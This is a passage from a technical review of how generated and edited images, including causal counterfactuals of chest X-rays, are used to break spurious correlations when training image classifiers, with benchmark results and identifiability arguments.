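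Results for the smaller ResNet-18 are easier to interpret because the researchers trained these networks from scratch. Accuracy was 20.5% with ImageNet alone, 20.6% with sampled images added and 22.1% with steered images added. Sampling made almost no difference, as expected from the causal argument, and steering gave a small gain. These figures date from 2020, and networks trained on billions of web images have since reached 88% on the same classes.

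The researchers also trained ResNet-50 on generated images only and tested it on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was at best 42.7% with sampled images and 45.1% with steered images. When both used the same limit on the random numbers, a setting that trades realism for variety, the gap was wider, at 39.1% against 45.1%. Since the usual correlations still hold in ordinary photographs, this gain probably comes more from greater variety in the images than from breaking those correlations.

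### Interventions written as text

With a text-to-image model, anyone can set an object's environment by naming both the object and its surroundings in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues studied this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model trained on captioned web images. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt.

Researchers have compared several ways of generating the missing scenes with an image model. The simplest generates an image from text alone. SDEdit starts from an existing image with noise added, instead of pure noise, so the result resembles the original. ControlNet makes the new image follow the original's outlines, and InstructPix2Pix edits the original according to a written instruction.

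In most of the researchers' tests, a classifier trains on one kind of image, such as photographs, and has to recognise the same classes in other kinds, such as sketches and cartoons. The training data contains only one environment, so the generator has to supply images of each class in the others. For each training image, the researchers generated three to five new ones, covering the other environments.

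Besides PACS, which has four styles of picture, they used OfficeHome (65 object classes in four styles), NICO++ (60 classes in settings such as grass, water and dim light) and DomainNet (345 classes in six styles). The table gives ResNet-50's average accuracy over all choices of source. PixMix, which blends images with fractals and similar patterns, had the highest average of the ten older augmentation methods.

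| Accuracy on unseen environments (%) | PACS | OfficeHome | NICO++ | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only (ERM) | 62.0 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 25.3 | 54.8 |
| PixMix | 67.1 | 61.4 | 69.5 | 25.5 | 55.9 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 66.8 | 62.3 | 70.3 | 27.7 | 56.8 |
| ControlNet | 74.5 | 65.4 | 71.5 | 30.0 | 60.4 |
| SDEdit | 76.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 31.9 | 61.0 |
| Retrieved web images | 82.9 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 31.1 | 63.6 |
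| Generated from text alone | 83.7 | 67.6 | 71.5 | 40.8 | 65.9 |

The wording of the prompts mattered little. With SDEdit, the average stayed between 60.8% and 61.2% whether the prompts were minimal ("a sketch of an elephant"), written by hand or written by a language model using either of two methods. But the language model's longer prompts helped on NICO++, where a name like "outdoor" is a vague description of the scene. On OfficeHome, the language model sometimes mistook the style "art" for an object and wrote prompts such as "art on a computer". Because the interventions are written in words, a person can spot and correct such errors before generating any images.

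Filtering had no consistent benefit either. The researchers used CLIP to score how well each image matched its class and its environment, then discarded the worst 10, 25 or 50%. Earlier studies had found filtering useful, and the difference may be due to better generators or different tasks.

Starting from an existing image made the results worse in most of these tests. Turning a photograph of a dog into a sketch requires changing nearly every pixel, and an edited image may stay too close to the original. But generating an image from text alone doesn't change just one thing about a particular scene. The new image shows a different dog, and Stable Diffusion fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, such as pose or lighting, according to the correlations in its own training data.

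The prompts name the environments that appear in the test, which could give the method an unfair advantage over older ones. Yuan and colleagues therefore repeated the PACS experiment with SDEdit, leaving out generated images of whichever style they tested on. Average accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 76.0%, still well above the 68.9% of the best older method on PACS. But with photographs as the source, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 57.5%, slightly below the best older method's 58.4%, while with sketches as the source it rose from 73.8% to 80.6%. Stable Diffusion was also trained on a web collection that contains many cartoons, so it has been exposed to that style even when nobody prompts for it.

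### A smaller gap with lower accuracy

Three further tests more closely resemble the cow and camel problem because their training data contain a spurious correlation. One uses nine broad classes from ImageNet and measures background bias as accuracy with a background from another image of the same class, minus accuracy with a background from a random class. These results are for ResNet-18.

| Training images | Same-class background (%) | Random background (%) | Gap |
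|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only (ERM) | 86.0 | 73.5 | 12.5 |
| PixMix | 92.0 | 79.8 | 12.2 |
| SDEdit | 83.0 | 73.3 | 9.6 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 88.2 | 78.9 | 9.3 |
| Retrieved web images | 80.1 | 73.8 | 6.3 |
| Generated from text alone | 75.8 | 69.6 | 6.2 |

Yuan and colleagues rank the methods by the gap in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds, which puts generating images from text alone first. But the classifier trained with those images was less accurate than ERM on both kinds of background, even though ignoring the background should have helped on the random ones. The gap shrank because accuracy fell more on same-class backgrounds. PixMix barely changed the gap and had the highest accuracy on random backgrounds. InstructPix2Pix narrowed the gap and raised accuracy on random backgrounds compared with ERM, so its result is better evidence that training with edited images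 can reduce a classifier's reliance on backgrounds.

One problem is that Stable Diffusion may redraw the object along with its surroundings. Its edits sometimes changed a dog's breed, for example. In separate runs, the researchers used exact masks to protect the object so that the model repainted only the background. This gave 80.6% accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 77.7% for SDEdit and 71.9% for ERM.

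The gain is clear in the second test, which uses portraits from CelebA. When the researchers reversed the correlation between hair colour and gender in the test images, accuracy was 77.2% with ERM, 86.6% with SDEdit and 90.0% with text alone. In the third test, each image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the texture fell from 72% with ERM to 51% with text alone.

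Image generation takes moderate computing resources. Stable Diffusion needed about 8 GB of memory and half a second per image on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics processor. Generating all the images for PACS took about four hours, and researchers can reuse them for any number of training runs.

### Retrieving images instead of generating them

Stable Diffusion was trained on a collection of images from the web, so Yuan and colleagues also searched that collection directly, using the same short prompts, and trained classifiers on the photographs and drawings they found. On PACS, the retrieved images raised accuracy by 20.9 points over ERM, almost as much as the 21.8 points from generating images with text alone. On OfficeHome, the retrieved images did better than any generated images.

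These results suggest that much of the benefit on these two benchmarks comes from the web images the generator was trained on, rather than from generation itself. PixMix uses only the source images, so it does worse than Stable Diffusion partly because it has less data to draw on. Retrieval selects images that already show the desired environment, so it is not an intervention in the causal sense. It can still make label and environment independent, because the researcher decides how many images of each combination to collect. This resembles reweighting a far larger dataset, in which fewer combinations have no images.

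The effect of the extra images is clearest on DomainNet. When the only real training images were quick doodles, ERM reached 6.9% accuracy on the other five styles, and adding images generated from text alone raised this to 48.4%. That is higher than with any other style as the real training source, even though doodles contain the least detail. The classifier apparently learned most of what it needed from the generated images, which covered exactly the five styles in the test. The test also left out the doodles, which are probably the hardest style to recognise.

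Generation has an advantage when retrieval doesn't find the right pictures. Retrieval added only 5.8 points on DomainNet, compared with 15.5 for generation from text alone. On the portraits with reversed correlation, retrieval reached 77.9%, barely above ERM. Stable Diffusion also produced suitable images for prompts such as "a clock in the rain" and "a cup in the amazon forest", while the search found none. The collection may still contain such images, since small changes in a query sometimes returned very different results. But the comparison suggests that the model can combine things that rarely or never occur together in its training images, which is what a researcher needs when a group has no images.

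The collection takes up more than 200 terabytes, while the model takes up about eight gigabytes. But with a search index, retrieval can be much faster than generation, and the retrieved images usually don't have the unrealistic details that generators produce.

### Randomised backgrounds and self-supervised training

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) combines a newer generator with the masks used in cutting and pasting. The method keeps each object and generates everything around it. One pretrained model detects the object from its class name, and a second marks its exact pixels. FLUX.1-Fill, a diffusion model that fills in missing parts of images, then generates a new background from a prompt. The program pastes the original object back with softened edges and discards any result in which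 the first model no longer detects the object.

Every image in Waterbirds gets four new backgrounds (an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest), regardless of the type of bird. Background and bird type are therefore uncorrelated among the generated images. The training set also includes the original images, so some correlation remains. Based on the group sizes in the paper, waterbirds make up about 17% of the images on land and 30% of those on water, compared with 1.6% and 85% in the original dataset.

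Yadav and colleagues then use the images in a way that cutting and pasting usually doesn't. Before the network learns any bird labels, it trains to recognise which images show the same bird. The network turns each image into a vector, and two versions of one bird on different backgrounds, $a$ and $b$, form a pair. The loss for $a$ is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_a,z_b)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{n\neq a}\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_a,z_n)/\tau\big)},$$

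where $z_n$ is the vector of image $n$, sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is a constant, here 0.2. The sum runs over all the other images in the batch. The loss is small when $a$ is much more similar to $b$ than to images of other birds. Two images that both show a forest often contain different birds, so relying on the forest makes the loss larger. This training is self-supervised, meaning that it needs no labels, since the program knows which versions it made from the same original.

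The network then learns the labels in six epochs. The first two give every group equal weight, and the rest use group DRO, which puts more weight on the group with the highest loss. The early layers learn more slowly than the later ones, so that they keep most of what they learned from the pairs.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
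| Group DRO | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| Last layer retrained | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| Yadav and colleagues | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

MetaShift contains photographs of cats on beds and sofas, and of dogs near benches and bicycles. Its test images show both animals on or near shelves. For NICO++, the researchers chose foxes and wolves and tested on images of them in autumn scenes and dim light. They deliberately left both conditions out of their prompts, so the improvement over ERM can't come from generated autumn scenes.

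The method is clearly better than retraining the last layer only on MetaShift. Its leads on the other two datasets are 0.2 and 0.1 points, smaller than the variation between runs. It also needs group labels. On Waterbirds, it does no better than the 93.0% that Roder and Schweighofer reported for swapping existing backgrounds, though the two training setups differ. More realistic backgrounds can't help much there because the test images are themselves made by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

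Yadav and colleagues argue that generated images are more useful for teaching a model to ignore the background than as additional training data. When they skipped the self-supervised stage, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 89.6%, below the 91.6% they list for group DRO without generated images. This supports their argument, although the group DRO figure may come from a different setup. But using the same learning rate for all layers lowered accuracy more, to 85.8%, so training details matter at least as much as the self-supervised stage.

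They generated about 19,000 images for Waterbirds, each 1,024 pixels square, and ran their experiments on an Nvidia A100. They don't report how long the generation took. FLUX is a much larger model than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it probably took considerably more than half a second per image.

### When nobody recorded the spurious attribute

Writing the prompts "ocean" and "forest" requires knowing that the background is the problem. Luo and colleagues designed SAGE for cases where nobody has recorded the spurious attribute or even identified it. Their method looks for rare types of image within each class and generates more of them:

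1. CLIP turns every training image into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar images within each class. The algorithm chooses the number of clusters itself.
2. Each cluster gets a new word in Stable Diffusion's vocabulary. The researchers adjust the model on prompts of the form "a photo of [class], [new word]", so that the word comes to stand for whatever the cluster's images have in common.
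3. The program merges clusters whose new words have ended up with nearly the same meaning.
4. It generates as many new images as there are in the training set, choosing a merged cluster $G$ of $N(G)$ images with probability

$$P(G)=\frac{1/N(G)}{\sum_{G'}1/N(G')}.$$

5. A classifier trains on the original and generated images by ERM.
6. The program generates a second, smaller set with the same number of images from every merged cluster, and the researchers retrain the classifier's last layer on it.

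A cluster of 25 images gets ten times as many new images as a cluster of 250. On Waterbirds, two of the clusters each consisted of 25 images of birds on unusual backgrounds.

This is not a full intervention, because each new word belongs to one class, so the program never combines a lake it learned from waterbirds with the word "landbird". Like reweighting, the method can only increase the share of combinations that already occur, but it adds variety instead of repeating the same few images.

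The clusters match the spurious attribute much better on some datasets than on others. On Waterbirds, 93.7% of images share the majority background of their cluster, compared with 86.0% when each class is treated as a single cluster. The second figure is high because most birds are on their usual background. On CelebA, where the spurious attribute is gender, the two figures are 98.2% and 58.0%. On MetaShift, they are 72.5% and 63.2%.

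The ablation experiments of Luo and colleagues show how much each part contributes.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images (ERM) | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| With images from unadjusted Stable Diffusion | 70.5 | 44.1 | 65.6 |
| With images for rare clusters | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| Original images, last layer retrained on generated set | 88.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
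| Full method | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

Images from the unadjusted model, which the researchers requested by class name only, lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets. The differences are small and come from single runs, but they are consistent with the argument that just sampling from a generator doesn't break a correlation. Images for rare clusters helped on all three datasets, but on Waterbirds and CelebA most of the improvement comes from retraining the last layer, which takes only a few hundred generated images.

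MetaShift is an exception to the comparison with reweighting. Its training set contains no cats outdoors and no dogs on sofas, so SAGE had no such clusters to enlarge, but accuracy still rose by 15 points. More varied images of cats indoors and dogs outdoors were apparently enough to make the classifier rely more on the animals.

SAGE had the best worst-group accuracy on all three datasets among the methods without group labels that Luo and colleagues list. They also claim that generated images can be better than real ones for retraining the last layer. On CelebA, the generated set gave 82.6% and a balanced set of real images gave 62.8%. But they used a simplified version of the retraining, with a single selection of images and no regularisation. The full procedure with real images reaches 88.3% in their own comparison.

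Without group labels, users of the method also can't measure worst-group accuracy, so they would have to find another way to choose the number of images to generate per cluster and the threshold for merging clusters. On Waterbirds, accuracy after retraining was 84.1% with 8 images per cluster, 88.6% with 12 and 85.9% with 16. The merging threshold differs between datasets.

Luo and colleagues adjusted Stable Diffusion on two Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards, going through the training images 100 times, and used one card for everything else. They don't report running times, but Yuan and colleagues measured half a second per image with the same model. At that speed, generating 4,795 images for Waterbirds would take about 40 minutes, and 162,770 for CelebA about 23 hours.

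### Images that web models handle badly

Birds, faces and pets are common on the web, but Yuan and colleagues also tried Stable Diffusion on microscope images of tissue from Camelyon17, images of human cells and overhead photographs of wheat. The differences between hospitals are hard to describe, so the researchers had the model learn a new word from four sample images of the target environment, much as SAGE does for its clusters. The edited tissue images were unrealistic, the cells came out distorted, and the wheat sometimes turned into other plants. SAGE also adjusts the model itself, which might help, but its tests don't include images of this kind.

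Simple transformations can also work better when the environment differs only in image quality. On small photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage, SDEdit raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 75.1%, while PixMix reached 78.6% without a generator.

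## Counterfactual medical images from causal models

Editing a medical image requires more control than putting a dog on a beach, where letting a generator fill in whatever the text prompt leaves out may do little harm. In medicine, the variable being changed often has effects of its own, which should change with it while everything else stays the same. For example, a different scanner should alter the contrast and noise of an image but not the tumour, and changing a patient's recorded sex should alter the anatomy that depends on sex but not the patient's age.

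Kumar, Pertzov and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, adapted Stable Diffusion to MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. When they prompted the model to remove the signs of an enlarged heart, the patient's pacemaker disappeared too, although other medical devices stayed. The training labels mentioned only "support devices", so the model had learned the link between enlarged hearts and pacemakers from the images. But people also need pacemakers for conditions that an X-ray doesn't show, so making the heart normal-sized doesn't justify removing the pacemaker.

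Changing the patient's age in the prompt also changed signs of pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. This side effect may be correct, since age plausibly raises the risk of effusion. But the prompt can't be used to allow this side effect and forbid the other, because both come from correlations in the training data. A causal model makes this possible, because changing a variable affects only the variables that can be reached by following arrows from it. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), for example, assumes an arrow from age to effusion.

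### Three steps for one patient

Suppose that age $A$ affects the volume of fluid $F$, and that both affect lung volume $L$. In an invented model with volumes in litres,

$$F := 0.01A+U_F,\qquad L := 7-0.02A-0.8F+U_L.$$

$U_F$ and $U_L$ stand for everything else about the patient that matters, such as heart disease or height. One patient is 70 years old, with 1.0 litre of fluid and a lung volume of 4.6 litres. Working out what her lungs would be like without the fluid takes three steps:

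1. **Abduction** infers her unobserved factors. $U_F = 1.0-0.7 = 0.3$, and $U_L = 4.6-(7-1.4-0.8) = -0.2$.
2. **Action** sets the variable, replacing the equation for fluid with $F:=0$.
3. **Prediction** recomputes everything downstream. $L = 7-1.4-0-0.2 = 5.4$.

She is still 70, because no arrow runs from fluid to age. Setting her age to 50 instead would change both other variables, to 0.8 litres of fluid and a lung volume of 5.16 litres. To produce images, the model needs one more equation, which turns these variables and another unobserved factor, $U_X$, into pixels. $U_X$ covers details such as the shape of her ribs and how she stood.

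Sampling from the interventional distribution skips the first step. It sets $F$ to zero and draws a new age and $U_L$ from the population. If the average age is 60 and $U_L$ averages zero, lung volume averages 5.8 litres and varies from person to person. This patient's counterfactual value is lower, at 5.4 litres, because she is older than average and her lungs are smaller than the model would otherwise predict.

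Training with ERM requires only images from the interventional distribution, because ERM doesn't use the information that two images show the same patient. Counterfactuals of a representative sample of patients also follow this distribution, because their inferred factors, pooled across patients, have the same distribution as in the population. Sampling new images and generating counterfactuals of real ones are therefore both valid in principle, and the choice between them is practical. Matched pairs are needed only for other purposes, such as testing a classifier on two versions of one X-ray.

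### Abduction with a diffusion model

For images, the difficult step is abduction, since nobody can solve for $U_X$ by hand. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, use a deterministic diffusion model, which always turns the same starting noise and variables into the same image. The model can also run approximately in reverse, from the patient's image and her actual variables to the noise $u$ that would have produced the image. The researchers then change a variable, update whatever depends on it, and run the model forwards from $u$.

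The recovered noise mostly records the layout of the image, and it enters only at the start, so the patient's identity can drift as the model removes noise. Semantic abduction adds a second unobserved factor. An encoder network compresses the image $x$ into a short code $z$, and the diffusion model receives this code unchanged at every step:

$$u=h^{-1}(x;\,z,v),\qquad \tilde{x}=h(u;\,z,\tilde{v}).$$

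Here $h$ is the diffusion model, $v$ are the patient's actual variables, $\tilde{v}$ are the variables after the change, and $\tilde{x}$ is the counterfactual image.

The variables given to a diffusion model tend to have little effect on the image it generates. A common remedy is guidance, which computes each step with and without the variables and amplifies the difference. Stronger guidance makes the requested change more reliable but preserves less of the original image, as Rasal and colleagues' results for handwritten digits show. Reconstruction error measures how much an image changes when the variables stay the same.

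| Method | Guidance strength | Reconstruction error (× 100) | Requested digit recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1.5 | 0.62 | 99.6 |
| Noise only | 3 | 1.92 | 99.95 |
| Noise and code | 1.5 | 0.34 | 97.5 |
| Noise and code | 3 | 1.20 | 99.9 |

With weak guidance, the code nearly halves the reconstruction error but lowers accuracy by about two points. An earlier diffusion method had an error of 0.41 but produced the requested digit only 17% of the time. A low reconstruction error therefore means little by itself, because a method can achieve it by hardly changing the image.

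The code can also preserve too much, since Rasal and colleagues don't guarantee that it excludes information about the variables to be changed. In a fuller digit model without guidance, the requested digit was recognisable in 83% of images with the code and 96% without it, perhaps because the code still contained the old digit. Similarly, an edited X-ray might still show traces of the old disease.

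As a side effect, guidance exaggerates the influence of every conditioning variable, including those nobody changed. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) studies this amplification in MIMIC-CXR for race, sex and pleural effusion.

Even with an explicit causal graph, an intervention can change attributes that the graph leaves out. When Rasal and colleagues edited portraits to make people smile, some of the people also lost their hair or glasses. The researchers reduced this problem by adding baldness, hats, lipstick and gender to the model and holding them fixed.

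They also used semantic abduction to remove the small triangular and circular skin markers in some mammograms, which classifiers can mistake for evidence of cancer. The model treated the markers, breast density and cancer as separate causes of the image, so the researchers could remove the markers while keeping the other two fixed. The model removed 95% of the triangles and 92% of the circles. Removing the markers is an intervention on environment features that leaves the cancer label unchanged, but these percentages don't measure whether the signs of cancer also stayed the same.

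### Why the true counterfactual is not identified

The lung calculation gave a single answer because the equations were known. Several sets of equations can fit the same images equally well but give different answers about what would have happened to a particular patient. A counterfactual is identified only if all models that fit the data and satisfy the stated assumptions give the same answer.

*Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) proves that images and their labels almost never identify such counterfactuals, and that knowing the causal graph is still not enough. In a simplified version of its example with faces, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair, and age is the only recorded cause. This information doesn't determine how likely a young person without grey hair would be to have it if she were old.

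- If everyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old, the additional 20% must come from the 80% who are not grey when young. The answer is 20/80, or 25%.
- If separate, independent factors determine greyness at each age, the answer is 40%.
- If nobody who is grey when young would be grey when old, the whole 40% must come from those 80%. The answer is 50%.

All three models predict the same photographs. They also predict the same results for an experiment that could assign ages at random, because each person would still be seen at only one age. If the intervention changed the scanner instead of age, repeat scans of the same person could help show which model is right, but nobody can photograph the same person at two ages on the same day.

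Further assumptions can single out one answer. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) assumes no hidden confounders and a monotone mechanism. For a single number such as lung volume, monotone means that people keep their rank. Someone whose lungs are larger than those of 30% of people in her situation would still rank at the 30th percentile after the intervention. In the hair example, this assumption selects the first answer, 25%.

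An image contains thousands of numbers, which have no natural ranking. It isn't enough for the mechanism to be invertible, so that each image corresponds to exactly one setting of the noise. Someone could rotate the noise by a different angle for each scanner, and the noise as a whole would look the same, but each patient would get a different counterfactual. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues generalise the ranking condition to

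$$\langle f(v,u_1)-f(v,u_2),\;u_1-u_2\rangle\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $f$ is the mechanism and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are any two settings of the noise. Moving the noise in some direction must never move the image in the opposite direction overall. For a given noise distribution and under some technical conditions, exactly one mechanism of a particular monotone type fits the data, so the counterfactual is unique. But the images can't show whether real scanners or diseases work this way.

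The choice of model matters less for training data than for claims about individual patients. All three models of grey hair would produce equally good training sets, because a training set only needs the right share of grey-haired people at each age, regardless of which individuals they are. But a doctor's claim about how a patient's tumour would have looked under another treatment depends on the model used.

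### Changing the label instead of the environment

To train a classifier to ignore the environment, one only has to break the link between label and environment in the training set. Reddy and colleagues prove that their measure of confounding falls to zero after an intervention on the label features, the confounded environment features, or both. To train a classifier to ignore colour, one can therefore take a green 3 and either change its colour or turn it into a 7.

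They choose to change the digit, since this requires one intervention however many environment features there are. Their algorithm trains a generator that takes the label as an input. It then uses the generator to produce versions of training images with a different label feature, and adds these to the training set with the matching label. The method still needs counterexample images, because the researchers train the generators on the part of the data where the spurious correlation is absent.

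In three of the four datasets, which contain images of digits, 95% of the training images follow a fixed pairing of the digit with one colour, two colours or two textures. The fourth contains CelebA portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. None of the test sets has the added correlation.

| Accuracy (%) | One colour | Two colours | Textures | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.8 | 50.1 | 41.8 | 91.2 |
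| Counterexamples repeated | 75.4 | 57.4 | 45.5 | 92.6 |
| Images from a GAN | 61.3 | 41.0 | 17.5 | 90.8 |
| Images from a diffusion model | 80.3 | 73.8 | 62.7 | 94.7 |

Both generators simulate the same intervention, but the GAN did worse than ERM on every dataset and the diffusion model did best. Image quality evidently matters at least as much as the choice of intervention.

In a second CelebA experiment, the classifier had to recognise smiles, which were correlated with gender. Diffusion images raised accuracy from 80.9% to 87.4%, but training only on the real images without the correlation gave 88.5%. Reddy and colleagues point out that this subset contained at least 3,000 images of each group. With that many real counterexamples, generating images may not be worth the effort.

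### Sex and pleural effusion in chest X-rays

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, tested whether causal arrows make synthetic X-rays more useful for training. They used 187,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert and assumed the same graph as in the lung example, in which age affects effusion and both affect lung volume. They also fed sex into the image generator, with no arrows to the other three variables.

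They then selected training images to create a spurious correlation between effusion, the label, and sex, which serves as the environment variable. At a bias level of 0.9, 10% of the men and 90% of the women had an effusion, and the rest were healthy. At 0.5, sex and effusion were unrelated, and at 1, every man was healthy and every woman had an effusion.

The researchers compared three ways of deciding what else changes when someone changes a variable. Removing the fluid from the 70-year-old patient illustrates the difference:

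- **Deterministic** conditioning keeps every other variable fixed, so her lungs remain compressed although the fluid has gone.
- **Undirected** conditioning follows correlations in both directions, so her lungs expand but she also becomes younger.
- **Causal** conditioning follows the arrows, so her lungs expand and her age stays the same.

The measurements broadly agreed with this. After effusion status was changed, the age estimated from the image was off by an average of 9.7 years with undirected conditioning, 3.5 with deterministic and 3.8 with causal.

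For each type of conditioning, the researchers generated images both by editing real X-rays to make counterfactuals and by sampling new X-rays. Either way, they added one synthetic image for every real one, with the bias reversed. If 90% of the real men were healthy, 10% of the synthetic men were, so 50% of all the men were healthy. Synthetic images without any correlation would have left 70% of the men healthy. The researchers repeated the experiment with most of the labels hidden and used the generator's encoder to predict them.

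The table shows each effusion classifier's area under the curve (AUC) on images without the added bias, averaged over three runs. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random patient with an effusion higher than a random patient without one, so guessing gives 50%.

| AUC (%) | All labels, bias 0.5 | All labels, bias 0.9 | All labels, bias 0.95 | 1% of labels, bias 0.5 | 1% of labels, bias 0.95 | Average of all 21 settings |
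|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 91.4 | 85.1 | 81.8 | 78.3 | 72.8 | 78.9 |
| New images, deterministic | 92.0 | 85.1 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| New images, undirected | 91.0 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 76.1 | 82.2 |
| New images, causal | 91.8 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| Edited images, deterministic | 91.2 | 84.3 | 82.6 | 81.9 | 73.8 | 79.8 |
| Edited images, undirected | 91.9 | 86.7 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 75.6 | 81.5 |
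| Edited images, causal | 91.6 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 74.7 | 81.7 |

Synthetic images helped on average, but not in every setting. With all labels and a bias of 0.9, new images from the causal model lowered the AUC by 1.6 points. At a bias of 0.95, the best result was 84.3%, which recovers only about a quarter of the 9.6 points lost to the bias. The synthetic images balanced the group sizes perfectly, so they must have been imperfect substitutes for real X-rays of healthy women and of men with effusions.

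At a bias of 1, real images alone gave 50.3%, and adding the synthetic images raised this to 52.7% at best. The generator's training data included no men with an effusion, so it could not separate the visible features of sex from those of the disease, and the causal graph did not supply the missing information.

The largest gain in the table, from 78.3% to 87.2%, came when there were few labels and no bias to correct. Much of the benefit with few labels therefore probably comes from using unlabelled X-rays rather than from breaking the correlation.

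The direction of the arrows hardly affected the average AUC. Causal conditioning beat undirected conditioning by less than 0.2 points for both new and edited images, though both beat deterministic conditioning by more than 1.4 points. The small effect of direction isn't surprising, because sex lies outside the graph and all three methods can vary it independently of effusion. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the extra information about age and lung size helped counteract the bias.

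Edited images were slightly more realistic than new images. With undirected and causal conditioning, they also worked a little better when all labels were available. New images were more varied and worked better when labels were scarce.

Direction mattered more for fairness between age groups. The researchers trained classifiers on CheXpert with 10% of the labels, then tested them on MIMIC-CXR. Adding edited images from the causal model raised the AUC from 87.3% to 89.7%. The gap between the best and worst age groups was 8.7 points with real images alone, and fell to 7.7 with undirected conditioning, 6.7 with causal and 6.2 with deterministic. Undirected conditioning probably narrowed the gap least because it makes patients look younger when it removes an effusion, which strengthens the link between age and disease in the training set.

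A wrong graph can remove the advantage of causal conditioning. In experiments with coloured digits, where Ibrahim and colleagues knew the true graph, the causal method was always the best or close to it. When they reversed the arrows in the model, the causal method did only as well on each intervention as the worse of the other two methods.

### Plausible images with the wrong disease signs

An X-ray can look realistic and still contradict its label. When Ibrahim and colleagues changed lung size, the apparent effusion status should have stayed the same, because the causal graph has no arrow from lung size to effusion. It flipped in 31% of images with causal conditioning, 32% with deterministic conditioning and 56% with undirected conditioning. Using the causal model to vary lung size in 1,000 X-rays while keeping the old labels would add about 310 apparently mislabelled images to the training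 set. The true number may be lower, because a separate network classified the effusion status and may have treated small lungs as a sign of fluid.

Direct changes to effusion status were more reliable, with an error of 6 to 7%. But these errors do more harm if they are concentrated in one group. Suppose a generator was trained on few images of men with effusions, and draws healthy lungs in a fifth of the images meant to show such men. The classifier then learns to associate healthy male lungs, but not healthy female ones, with the label "effusion", so the synthetic images would replace one link between sex and disease with another.

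The risk depends on what the researcher changes. Removing a skin marker or imitating another scanner leaves the real signs of disease in place if the edit doesn't blur or erase them. Changing the diagnosis, as in the effusion study, requires the generator to create those signs. Reddy and colleagues' shortcut of changing only the label feature is therefore riskier for X-rays than for digits, because anyone can check whether a generated digit matches its label.

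Common quality scores may not reveal the problem. Kumar and colleagues' prompted edits to the disease stayed closer to the original X-rays than an explicit causal model's edits did, and they shifted a disease classifier's output more. Yet theirs was the method that removed pacemakers along with enlarged hearts. If a classifier has learned to treat a pacemaker as a sign of an enlarged heart, removing the pacemaker will make the edit look more successful.

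## Testing whether a simulated intervention worked

A simulated intervention can fail in four ways that common quality scores may miss, and each needs its own test. The edit may have changed the image's correct label or left traces of the old environment. After editing, the environment may still predict the label, or the edits may have introduced a new cue that predicts it.

### Labels that no longer match

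Blind relabelling can reveal edits that changed an image's correct label. The researcher mixes edited images with untouched ones and asks people to label them all, without telling them which images are edited or what the recorded labels are. The untouched images provide a baseline, because people also disagree with some of the recorded labels of real images. If experts' labels differ from the recorded ones on 8% of real X-rays and 20% of edited ones, editing accounts for about 12 percentage points of the disagreement on edited images.

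She should also compare the label error rates of the groups. If 5% of all labels are wrong and the errors all fall in one of four equally large groups, 20% of that group is mislabelled.

Because experts' time is expensive, researchers often use classifiers instead, but the result depends heavily on the classifier. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) used its generator, RadCF, to add or remove pleural effusions, then classified the same images with six public models. The share of images whose diagnosis had changed ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, depending on the model.

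A competing generator was trained with feedback from classifiers. The researchers' own effusion classifier detected the requested change in 99.1% of that generator's images, but the six public models detected it in only 63 to 77%. All six ranked the generators in nearly the same order, so classifiers can help researchers choose a generator even if they can't confirm that the labels are right.

### Traces of the old environment

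To test whether the environment still predicts the label, a researcher can train a predictor of $Y$ from $E$ on the new dataset and measure its accuracy on held-out examples. If the intervention worked and the dataset has equally many cows and camels, the predictor should be right half the time. A table of counts is enough when $E$ is either grass or sand, but a trained predictor helps when $E$ combines several conditions, such as the hour, the weather and the viewpoint.

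$E$ should be the ground shown in the image, which may differ from the ground in the prompt. Suppose someone requests 100 images for each pairing of cow or camel with grass or sand, but the generator puts a fifth of the cows meant for sand on grass, and a fifth of the camels meant for grass on sand. Animal and ground are uncorrelated in the prompts, but the images show 120 cows and 80 camels on grass, and 80 cows and 120 camels on sand. The visible ground therefore predicts the animal correctly 60% of the time, rather than 50%.

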